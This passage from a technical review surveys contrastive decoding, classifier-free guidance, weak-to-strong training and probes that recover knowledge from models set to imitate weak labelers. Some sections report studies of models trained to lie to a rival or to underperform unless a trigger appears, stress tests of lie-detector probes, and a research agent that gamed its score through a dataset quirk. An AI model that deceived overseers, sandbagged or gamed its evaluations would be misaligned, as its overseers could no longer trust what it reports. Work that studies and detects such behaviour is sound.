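where a sets how far past the expert to go.

The formula comes from drawing a line through the two predictions. Put the novice at position 0 and the expert at position 1, and let the score of answer y at position t be

(1 − t) · log p_novice(y) + t · log p_expert(y).

Positions between 0 and 1 blend the two. At position 1 + a, the score is

log p_expert(y) + a · [log p_expert(y) − log p_novice(y)],

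and converting these scores back into probabilities gives the formula. At a = 0 it returns the expert's own predictions. Unlike the chess model Allie's line of rating vectors, this line runs through the network's outputs, so the network only ever sees familiar tags.

### When the truth overtakes a shared error

The contrast multiplies the expert's probability for each answer y by the growth factor p_expert(y) / p_novice(y) raised to the power a. Suppose there are three possible answers: the truth, an error that mostly novices make, and an error that experts make too. The table contrasts one expert with two novices, M and N, at a = 1.

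| | Truth | Novice error | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Novice M | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Growth from M to the expert | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Result of the contrast with M | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Novice N | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Growth from N to the expert | 1.33 | 0.25 | 1.67 |
| Result of the contrast with N | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The expert's most probable answer is the shared error. With novice M, the truth becomes more probable than the shared error once a exceeds about 0.16, because the truth is four times as probable under the expert as under M, while the shared error is equally probable under both. With novice N, the shared error grows faster than the truth, so the contrast strengthens the error. The truth's probability falls as a increases, reaching 0.29 at a = 3.

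As a increases, the contrast favors the answer whose probability grows fastest with skill, which may not be the correct one. For example, an answer based on an outdated rule that people learn only in professional training would grow quickly in probability from novice to expert. The expert's predictions are the same in both halves of the table, so we can't tell from them which result to expect. If the expert and the novice make identical predictions on a question, every growth factor is 1 and the contrast changes nothing.

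### Keeping absurd answers out

An absurd answer can have a huge growth factor. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) contrasted a large language model with a small one from the same family. In one example, where "1961" was a sensible next word, the large model gave the meaningless token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion and the small model gave it 8 in 100 trillion, a growth factor of about 37,500. At a = 2, "NetMessage" would score 3 × 10⁻⁹ × 37,500², or about 4, while a sensible word whose probability rose from 0.25 to 0.5 would score 0.5 × 2², or 2.

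Their remedy is a plausibility cut-off, which keeps an answer only if

p_expert(y) ≥ c · (the expert's highest probability for any answer),

with c = 0.1. The cut-off also protects easy answers. Both models were about 99% sure of how to finish the word "unicorn", so the right ending had a growth factor of almost exactly 1 and would have lost to nonsense. But no other ending could reach a tenth of 99%, which left the right one as the only candidate. The cut-off does nothing about the shared error in the table, since the expert considers that error highly plausible.

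Li and colleagues rank the words that pass the cut-off by the growth factor alone, which corresponds to a very large a. Their method therefore depends heavily on the cut-off. When they removed it, the text's score on MAUVE, which measures similarity to human writing on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

With the cut-off, the method worked well for continuing news, stories and encyclopedia articles. Human judges preferred its coherence 2.6 times as often as that of nucleus sampling, a standard way to sample from a model's more probable words, and its fluency 1.4 times as often. Li and colleagues attribute this to small models having the same faults as large ones, such as repetition and drifting off topic, but to a greater degree. A much cruder novice, which looked only at the last two words, worked less well because its mistakes didn't resemble the expert's. The contrast didn't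 help with summarization, where both models' most probable outputs were already good.

### An expert and an anti-expert

Contrastive decoding uses an existing weaker model as the novice. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) instead trained the novice on bad examples. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, the expert, on about 1.4 million online comments that no rater had marked as toxic, and another copy, the novice, on about 160,000 that at least half of the raters had marked as toxic. They then subtracted the novice's scores from the expert's and added twice the difference to the original GPT-2's scores. The table shows how often a model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, according to an automatic classifier. Perplexity measures how surprising the text is to a larger model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

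| Model | At least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GPT-2 plus the contrast | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| GPT-2 contrasted with the toxic model only | 19.1% | 52.0 |

Imitating non-toxic comments hardly helped, but amplifying the difference between non-toxic and toxic comments cut toxicity by three quarters. Both kinds of comment come from the same websites, so most of what they have in common, such as an informal style, cancels out in the difference. About 650 toxic comments were enough to match the best earlier method. Human raters also found less toxicity, though they saw a smaller difference than the classifier did. The method is unusually well suited to avoiding toxicity because moving a reply even further from toxic writing seldom makes it wrong.

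### Steps that go too far

On questions with right and wrong answers, too large a step lowers accuracy. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) used the formula above, with the cut-off, to contrast LLaMA models of several sizes with a 1.5-billion-parameter novice. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K's grade-school math problems that the LLaMA models solved.

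| Expert's parameters | a = 0 | a = 0.25 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 10.7 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| 13 billion | 17.0 | 21.0 | 22.9 | 20.4 |
| 30 billion | 35.2 | 40.0 | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| 65 billion | 51.0 | 57.7 | 56.8 | 44.6 |

The largest model gained 6.7 points from a small step, but at a = 1 it scored 6.4 points below its original score. The choice of novice also mattered, and a 7-billion-parameter one made the largest model worse. Even at a = 0.5, accuracy fell on two tests of factual recall, from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA and from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA. On MATH's competition problems, the largest model's accuracy fell from 10.6% to 10.3%. O'Brien and Lewis suspect that the contrast can't help with tasks far beyond the expert's ability, because it amplifies what the expert has learned better than the novice.

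Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, explain both the gains and the losses. They prove that the contrast predicts what a larger, hypothetical model would say, provided that each word's score changes in a straight line with the logarithm of model size. In the notation used here, the hypothetical model's size is

expert's size × (expert's size / novice's size)^a.

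For the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA and its small novice, a = 1 corresponds to a model with about 2.8 trillion parameters. A real model of that size, trained the same way, should solve more grade-school problems than the 65-billion one. The contrast solved fewer, so the scores can't have followed straight lines that far.

One reason is that when the small model already gives the right answer a high probability, the large model can't raise it much further. In an example from Chang and colleagues, the clues in a question point to bees. Both models identify this answer, but only the large one also identifies "invertebrates", which is worse because many invertebrates cannot fly. Suppose both models give "bees" a probability of 0.6, while "invertebrates" rises from 0.02 in the small model to 0.2 in the large one. At a = 1, "bees" scores 0.6 and "invertebrates" scores 2, so the worse answer wins.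 The cut-off doesn't exclude "invertebrates", because 0.2 is well above a tenth of 0.6. Chang and colleagues call this problem "obvious blindness".

They reduce it by also using models of intermediate size during training, and by fitting a curve that levels off rather than a straight line. On two datasets, a 6.9-billion-parameter model using this method predicted the right words about as well as, or better than, a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family. A student with tags for labelers of several skill levels could supply similar intermediate points.

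The contrast also amplifies differences unrelated to skill. Chang and colleagues point out that if the novice's training text mentioned Biden more often than the expert's did, the contrast would favor Trump, even in a sentence about who was president from 2021 to 2025. Human labelers also differ in such ways. If the expert in a dataset writes longer answers than the novice, the contrast will make the student's answers even longer.

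### One network with and without its tag

The systems above need at least two models, but a tagged student can make both predictions itself. Image generators have worked this way for years. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by a tag such as a caption. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network both with the tag and with a blank in its place. At each step, the network makes a prediction with the tag and another without it, and the system uses

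(1 + a) · (prediction with the tag) − a · (prediction without the tag).

These predictions describe which way the log probability increases, so this is the contrast formula with the untagged student as the novice. According to *Generative Models* (2026), DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion used the technique.

With a quality tag, the tagged prediction is proportional to the untagged one, p(y | x), times the scorer's probability of giving that score, p(q | x, y). Contrasting the two predictions gives

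p(y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(q | x, y)^(1 + a),

which makes the scorer's opinion count 1 + a times. In the earlier example where a "good" tag raised an answer's probability from 10% to 50%, the contrast with a = 1 raises it to 90%. The scorer's mistakes count for more as well.

In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) applied this to agents that learn from recorded behavior. They tagged each recorded action as good if its estimated return was at least the average for that situation, and removed the tag from a tenth of the examples. On standard simulated tasks, performance rose with the step size up to a point, then broke down. When the tag was instead a goal to reach, the contrast sometimes doubled the success rate. Operators can choose the step size after a single training run, whereas many older methods need a new run for each setting.

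The gain is slightly puzzling for the good-or-bad tag, because in theory each action is either good or not, so p(q | x, y) is 1 or 0 and raising it to a higher power changes nothing. Frans and colleagues still found that the step size mattered, perhaps because a real network learns a blurred boundary between good and bad actions.

The robot controller in *π∗0.6* (2025) has a similar tag for good actions. As *ExToken* (2026) describes the training, the controller learns to act both with and without the tag from data that include the robot's own poor attempts. The developers chose not to rely on large steps, which they warn can push the robot's movements to the extremes of what it has seen and make its behavior aggressive. They got good results more easily by changing how good an action had to be to get the tag.

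In language models, the prompt can take the place of the tag. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, contrasted predictions made with and without the prompt, which strengthens the prompt's influence whatever its content. They reported gains comparable to doubling a model's size.

None of this work used labeler tags. The image generators used tags for content, the agents used tags for quality or goals, and contrastive decoding and DExperts used no tags. An operator could try the contrast on a student trained with labeler tags, without further training, by running it once with the expert's tag and once with the novice's. Both predictions would come from the same network, so differences in model size or training text could not distort the result, although differences in the labelers' habits still could.

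The blank tag would work less well as the novice, because the untagged prediction averages over all labelers, including the expert. If the expert and novice M each wrote half of the labels, the untagged student would give the truth a probability of 0.25, and the growth factor would be 1.6 instead of 4.

### Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

The contrast can also supply a training signal. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) describes a method called T-REX that starts from recordings of mediocre play, ranked from worst to best. A network learns to assign a reward to each moment of a game so that the better of two recordings gets the higher total. The network is trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, as chatbot reward models are. A new agent then plays the game and learns to earn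 as much of this reward as it can.

For eight Atari games, the researchers used 12 recordings each from partly trained agents. The scores for T-REX are the best of three runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q∗bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

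T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, while a method that imitated the demonstrations did worse than the average demonstration in every game. With rankings from crowd workers, who ordered between 63% and 88% of the pairs correctly, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five games. The rankings affect only the reward, and the agent never receives a rank or a player's name as a tag.

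In Pong, T-REX's learned reward favored long games with no clear winner, probably because the better recordings were of agents that lost more slowly and the reward extended that trend. In Q∗bert, the reward predicted the true score of good play poorly, but the agent found a repeatable trick that appeared in none of the recordings, luring an enemy off the edge. Some of T-REX's success therefore comes from letting the agent try new behavior, which contrasting two fixed predictions can't do.

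### Weak models as teachers

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses the contrast between expert and novice to train a student that is stronger than its supervisor. The novice is a 3-billion-parameter model before training on preference judgments, and the expert is the same model afterward. A larger student first learns to imitate replies generated from this contrast, then learns to prefer them to its own.

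On two chatbot benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 35.2 before this training. Imitating the small expert's ordinary replies brought it to 35.9, imitating the contrasted replies brought it to 48.0, and the preference stage raised it to 52.7. The best results came at settings equivalent to *a* between about 1 and 2.3, with more random sampling. But these benchmarks measure which replies a judge prefers. The student's scores barely changed on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions (50.2 to 50.3), and on the MMLU exam (71.8 to 71.4). The contrast amplified what preference training had taught the small model, which evidently did not include more knowledge.

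Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, used the formula as the training target. They gave copies of one 4-billion-parameter model separate reinforcement learning in math and in coding, then trained the original model toward predictions beyond each specialist's, on the line from the original's predictions to the specialist's. The student outperformed all of its specialist teachers. Ordinary training toward the teachers (a = 0) did not achieve this, and neither did the method of Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, which takes the same kind of step with the models' weights instead of their predictions.

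An even simpler method needs only pairs of replies. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Tülu, an 8-billion-parameter model, to prefer a small model's replies to those of an even smaller one. The table shows average scores across 11 tests of knowledge, math, coding and other skills.

| Preference pairs | Average of the model that wrote the preferred replies | Student's average |
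|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu's original pairs, from much stronger models | | 63.0 |

The student improved even when the better of its two teachers scored more than 11 points below it. Simply imitating replies from weaker models made the student worse. The researchers assumed that the larger model's reply was better, without judging individual replies. When they checked with GPT-4o, its judgments matched this assumption 80.5% of the time. The replies had no tags showing which model wrote them, so the source affected training only by determining which reply the student learned to prefer.

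An experiment with formatting shows how far such training can overshoot. A model that normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per reply was trained to prefer replies with three headings to replies with two. Afterwards it averaged 81.1 headings per reply and made almost every word a heading. Imitating the three-heading replies would have lowered its average to 4.4. The pairs trained the model to write more headings without indicating a limit.

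The student's average score fell when it was trained to prefer replies from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter one. Geng and colleagues suspect that the rejected replies were so much better than the student's own that learning to avoid them suppressed good behavior.

They also prove when two weak teachers can improve a stronger student, in the case of a simple linear classifier. If one teacher is more accurate than the other, the difference between them always points partly toward the truth. It also contains the difference between their errors, which harms the student when it lines up with errors the student already makes. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of randomly chosen teacher pairs help, provided the classifier has more than 2,000 input features. Training must still stop before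 the student starts to fit the teachers' errors.

The theorem's random teachers make errors that are almost unrelated to the student's. Real models learn from much of the same text, and human experts often share the same training, so they are more likely to make the same errors. Amplifying the difference is harmful when the student already makes an error that the stronger teacher makes more often than the weaker one, as with the shared error and novice N.

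## Reading the stronger answer from a model set to a weak labeler

Setting a tag, or contrasting two tags, can only bring out knowledge that the student has. If a student set to a weak labeler gives a wrong answer, it may have failed to compute the right answer under that tag, or it may have computed it and given the weak labeler's answer anyway. The output is the same in both cases, so researchers look inside the network. Their main tool is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from the network's internal activity, such as whether a statement is true. If a probe recovers the right answer while the model gives a wrong one, the network encodes the right answer even under the weak labeler's tag.

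### Alice's answers in Bob's prompts

To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight open language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on 12 sets of two-choice questions. This produced one "quirky" model for each combination of model and question set, 96 in all. Every prompt named a character. The training label was correct if the character was Alice and followed a consistently flawed rule if it was Bob, so the names work as source tags for one perfect labeler and one flawed one.

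| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Is it the region's most populous city? |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Is its longitude greater than zero? |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the second contain a word like "not" or "never"? |
| Is this review positive or negative? | Does it contain a word from a list of 2,000 positive words? |
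| Is this sum correct? | Is it the true sum with the first digit raised by one? |

For example, Bob accepts 25 + 13 = 48 and rejects 38. His rule happens to give the right answer on many other questions, so nobody could find the truth by reversing what he says.

Mallen and colleagues considered three hypotheses about how such a model stores each character's knowledge. If the knowledge is context-dependent, the network represents Alice's answer only when the prompt names Alice, so no probe can find it in prompts that name Bob. If it is context-independent, the network represents both characters' answers in every prompt. Under the "chameleon" hypothesis, the network always represents the truth, or the view of some typical character, and then adjusts it to suit the character named.

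In the main test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt, then used them on the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt. This imitates a developer who can check only easy answers and worries about the hard ones. They measured the area under the curve, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, and calculated

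share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The best probe scored 0.79, which recovers 75% of the gap between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts. Without the step from easy to hard questions, the share recovered was 89%.

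A probe trained on the right answers in Bob's prompts recovered 98% of the gap, so those prompts contained nearly all of the information, and most of the shortfall came from training the main probes only on Alice's easy questions. Results varied by task, from 92% on hemispheres to 40% on science questions.

The results favor context-independent knowledge. Probes trained on Alice's answers kept predicting them in Bob's prompts, and probes trained on Bob's answers didn't switch to following the model's output in Alice's prompts. The second finding is hard to explain if the network carries only the truth from one context to another.

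The probes worked best in middle layers, though, while in later layers they sometimes followed whatever the model was about to say. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) found a related pattern in other language models. The direction that separates true from false completions changed least in the middle layers when context was added. In three of the four models, the directions with and without context moved apart again in later layers when the context contradicted what the model had learned.

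These conditions were favorable for a probe because there were only two characters and the fine-tuning changed the models only slightly. When the researchers trained all of the weights, the best share fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. They also doubt that a network has room to represent every character's knowledge in every context, and suggest testing this with more characters. A student trained on dozens of doctors might keep much less of each one's knowledge available under the others' tags.

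### A chess model set to a low rating

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question in Maia-2, the predecessor of the chess model Maia-3. Maia-2 takes the board and one of 11 rating groups as input, with the groups ranging from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The researchers kept the board and the weights fixed and changed only the rating group.

They used positions where the model blunders at its lowest setting, plays the best move at its highest, and doesn't switch back in between. A blunder here means a move that lowers the player's estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. About 1.15 million positions qualified.

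First, they trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a knight fork, a pinned rook or an enemy piece with more attackers than defenders. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy at every rating, where guessing would give 50%. Even probes trained at the highest rating and tested at the lowest scored about 93%. So the model still seems to represent these features when it plays badly.

But a simple program can compute all of these concepts from the board, which the network receives at every rating. Noticing that a piece is under attack is also far from enough to find the best move. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts leave out planning several moves ahead, which could be the difference between strong and weak players.

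In a second, more direct test, the researchers retrained only the output layer, which turns the network's final internal state into a score for each possible move. They trained a separate layer for each of 71 concepts to give the best move at every rating. In another experiment, they left the weights unchanged and amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept. The table shows how often the model chose the best move.

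| Rating setting | Original model | Amplified features | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

A new output layer can only reweight what the final state already contains. A layer trained only on states from the highest setting still reached 80.0% in the lowest band. Amplifying random features reached only 16.3%. This suggests that the network still carries much of what it needs to find the better move when it is set to a low rating.

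This result is limited because the researchers kept only positions where the model plays the best move at its highest rating setting. An operator could score 100% on these positions just by raising the rating, compared with 82.8% from retraining the output layer. The selection also excludes every position where the model misses the best move at all ratings. The experiment therefore shows that the move from the highest setting can be recovered at a low rating, but it can't show whether the network has found a better move that it doesn't play at any setting.

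Part of the gain may also come from using a separate layer for each concept. For example, the researchers trained the layer for an underdefended enemy piece on a given square using only positions where the best move dealt with that piece, so the layer could gain accuracy just by favoring captures on that square. From 1200 upward, a layer trained for one concept did worse than the original model, on average, in positions chosen for other concepts. Jiao and colleagues take this as a sign that the recovered knowledge is specific to each concept, but layers that had only learned to favor certain moves would produce the same pattern. Either way, an operator would have to know which concept mattered before choosing a layer.

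### Probes that follow the output instead of the truth

In Alice's prompts, the right answer is also the answer the model is about to give. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe trained only on these prompts could learn to read either one.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly this can fail. In a simple game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, until it lied to the rival every time. At the final layer, a probe trained only on conversations with the ally scored 0.006 on conversations with the rival, ranking the answers almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

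Someone who saw only the first probe's results might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth. The second probe was trained on both kinds of conversation, but it also had about twice as many training examples, which may account for some of its advantage. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may only be detecting a copy of it. When the model had to infer the bit, probes could still recover it, but only from deeper layers, and none of the models lied reliably.

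Jayabahu notes that training on both kinds of conversation requires examples of the model lying, labeled with the truth, which a developer may not have. With a tagged student, a developer can produce them by asking questions with known answers under each labeler's tag. The developer then trains the probe on the right answers, whichever tag is set. The weak labelers' tags supply the cases where the model's output differs from the truth.

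A similar remedy worked on language models playing characters. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested published probes on models playing 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. At first, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character. Most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B, but they could have done so by detecting which character was in the prompt. When both answers followed the character's prompt, three probes scored below 0.5.

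Further tests suggested that many of the probes tracked something else, such as whether the answer obeyed the instructions. The researchers then trained a new probe on examples that included questions where the prompt demanded a wrong answer. It scored 0.976 when both answers followed the character's prompt, so a probe can still identify what the ordinary assistant would say while the model plays a flat-earther.

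### Weaker characters in newer language models

Some language models reveal the stronger answer without any probe. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied 130 conversations in which teachers practiced on simulated schoolchildren, whose prompts gave them specific misconceptions. The researchers selected conversations in which the child departed from its profile at least once. Depending on the lesson, 37% to 67% of the departures showed knowledge or methods the child shouldn't have had. Because of this selection, the figures don't show how often such leaks happen.

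Prompting a model to play a child doesn't change its weights, whereas a tagged student learns to imitate its weak labeler through training. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) comes closer to that case. It fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a trigger and to imitate a weaker model otherwise, so the trigger works like a source tag with two values. The paper's probe compares the network's activity on each option of a multiple-choice question and picks the one the model seems to represent as correct. The probe's accuracy was 63% on questions the model could answer correctly but got wrong, and 34% on questions it couldn't answer.

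Dingeto also tested the probe after unlearning, a procedure that trains a model to lose knowledge of a topic. The probe's accuracy on that topic fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions whose answers the model had never known. An operator could use such a probe to check whether a student knows an answer that a better tag could bring out.

The kind of training may determine whether the better answer survives. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) trained models to play historical figures such as Darwin, then probed statements the figure would have believed but that we now know are false. On its scale, 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 examples in character raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05, and the model stood by them 14% of the time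 when challenged. A more intensive method, which also trained the model on descriptions of itself as the character, raised the scores by 0.12, and the model stood by the statements 62% of the time.

Emergent misalignment had a larger effect and raised false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. A student trained heavily on a weak labeler's mistakes might therefore come to represent some of them as true. Learning from a better labeler at the same time could prevent this, but Sturgeon and colleagues trained each model on only one character.

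### When a probe can check a tag

Setting a tag changes the input, and the whole network then produces the answer, so the answer can be an essay or a program. A probe is a separate classifier that reads the network's internal activity without changing the input. It can answer only the kind of question it was trained on, and it needs some questions with known answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a method between the two, which trains a second persona inside the model, rather than an outside classifier, to reveal information the model holds.

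If the best labeler has a tag, using that tag works better than probing the model under a weak labeler's tag. On hard questions, a probe trained on the right answers scored 0.87 in Alice's prompts, while the best probe carried over to Bob's prompts scored 0.79. Raising the chess model's rating also works better than giving it a new output layer.

A probe is more useful for checking an ideal-labeler setting, where nobody knows whether the student has understood the tag. The operator could train a probe on checked questions under all the real tags, then compare its answers with the student's answers under the ideal tag on unchecked questions. Mallen and colleagues note that a probe can help even if it is no more accurate than the model, as long as it makes different mistakes. The operator could first investigate the questions on which the probe and the student disagree. Agreement would be weaker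 evidence, because both may have learned the same mistake.

The operator can also use tags to check a probe without knowing any of the correct answers. The truth doesn't depend on who is answering, so a probe that reads it should give the same result when the operator switches the tag from a strong labeler to a weak one. If the result changes along with the student's output, the probe is probably reading the output rather than the truth.

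None of these experiments shows a model knowing more than its best labeler. Alice's labels were always right, so even a perfect probe could only match her. Jiao and colleagues kept only positions that the model solved at its highest rating, and von Klinski and colleagues discarded questions that the ordinary assistant got wrong. Dingeto did probe questions that models couldn't reliably answer even when they had no reason to hide anything. Across eight models, the probe picked the right option on those questions 28% to 40% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

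## Several weak supervisors of different strength

A student can become more accurate than its only labeler if it already knows much of the task before it sees a label. Burns and colleagues measured this with pairs of language models from the GPT-4 family. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, which made it the weak supervisor, and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. To find the student's ceiling, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

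PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The tasks were chess puzzles, the preference judgments behind ChatGPT's reward models, and 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained with a GPT-2-level supervisor. On chess, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the two models were closer in size. On preference judgments, the PGR was usually about 10%.

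A change to the training loss helped a great deal on the language tasks. The researchers added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradict the labels:

loss = (1 − γ) · (mismatch with the weak label) + γ · (mismatch with the student's own most probable answer),

where γ grows during training. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It sometimes did harm when the two models were close in size.

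### Errors that are easy to copy

The students succeeded partly because they were bad at imitating their supervisors. Larger students repeated their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones. Many students still improved at first and then got worse as they learned the mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

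In an appendix, Burns and colleagues made the weak supervisor trivial to imitate by ending every prompt with its verdict, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could match every training label by repeating the verdict, and it learned to do so. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and with the confidence loss from around 0.8 to 0.046.

They found the same thing in a simpler setting, where the student was a linear classifier. When the supervisor was a similar classifier that used only some of the student's input features, the student could reproduce its mistakes and hardly improved on it. When the researchers instead took correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisor's error rate, the student was much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

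This is a potential problem for source tags, because a tag also makes a labeler easier to predict. An untagged student has to average contradictory labels, so it may not learn some of the supervisors' mistakes. If the appendix result carries over, a tagged student will imitate each weak supervisor more closely under that supervisor's tag, and will be less accurate as a result. Tagging would then help only if changing the tag at test time improved accuracy by more than learning the mistakes had reduced it.

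### Later work with one supervisor

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. Students gained less from supervisors that were more similar to them before training, and the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85. A student can learn more from a supervisor whose knowledge differs from its own.

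The largest change came in April 2026, when Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. The student was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, its supervisor had half a billion, and the task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding.

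These numbers need careful interpretation. The agents never saw the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, so the correct answers guided their search for a method. Nobody supervising a model on questions beyond human ability would have such a score. One of the agents' methods also gave no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.

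That method, which had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, estimates how often the supervisor errs on each kind of example, much as Dawid and Skene did for human observers. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the supervisor's label with the student's own opinion. Suppose the student thinks reply A is better with probability 0.8, but the supervisor picks B. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time on examples like this, the probability for A falls to

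0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31,

and the label prevails. If the supervisor is right only 60% of the time, the probability for A stays at 0.73. The method corrects the labels before training, so the finished student has no tag to set.

One agent inferred source tags itself. Its coding task was to judge whether programs were correct, and it grouped them by which model had probably written them, then worked out which groups contained more correct programs. Wen and colleagues list this as a form of cheating because it exploits a quirk of the dataset.

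### A specialist for each image

All of this work used one supervisor at a time. *Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) divided the 1,000 kinds of object in the ImageNet photograph collection among two, four or eight specialist supervisors built on AlexNet, an image network from 2012. The student used the features of DINOv2, a much stronger network.

The student starts by learning from a generalist supervisor. Its own guess, ŷ, then determines which specialist labels each image x. The method picks the specialist z with the largest value of

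p(z | x) · p(ŷ | x, z),

where the first factor can simply be equal for all specialists. Suppose the student guesses that a photograph shows a husky. A specialist in dogs gives "husky" a probability of 0.2 and "malamute" 0.6, while a specialist in vehicles gives "husky" almost none. The dog specialist gets the job, and its label is "malamute". The student therefore needs to know only roughly what is in the picture to find a supervisor who can correct it. A further step discards labels that are too far from the student's own predictions.

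Each doubling of the number of specialists would have raised the accuracy of the labels by more than five percentage points if every example had been assigned to the right specialist. Assigning examples by the student's guesses achieved about two thirds of that gain. With eight specialists and the filtering step, the PGR was more than 15% higher than with the generalist alone. On DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings, sketches and other kinds of picture, six specialists raised the PGR by 14% to 17%. These comparisons are with the generalist rather than the best specialist, which on ImageNet would cover only 125 of the 1,000 kinds of object.

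The specialist's identity determines which label the student is trained on, and Liu and Alahi also train a temporary student for each specialist to help with the filtering. But the final student is trained only on images and labels, so nobody can use it afterwards to predict which label the dog specialist would have given.

*Compatibility Matters* (2026) makes a similar choice among teacher language models for every token the student writes. It favors either the most confident teacher or the one whose predictions or internal features are closest to the student's. The weakness of choosing by closeness is that a teacher that could correct a serious mistake by the student will look like a poor match.

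### Merging the supervisors' labels

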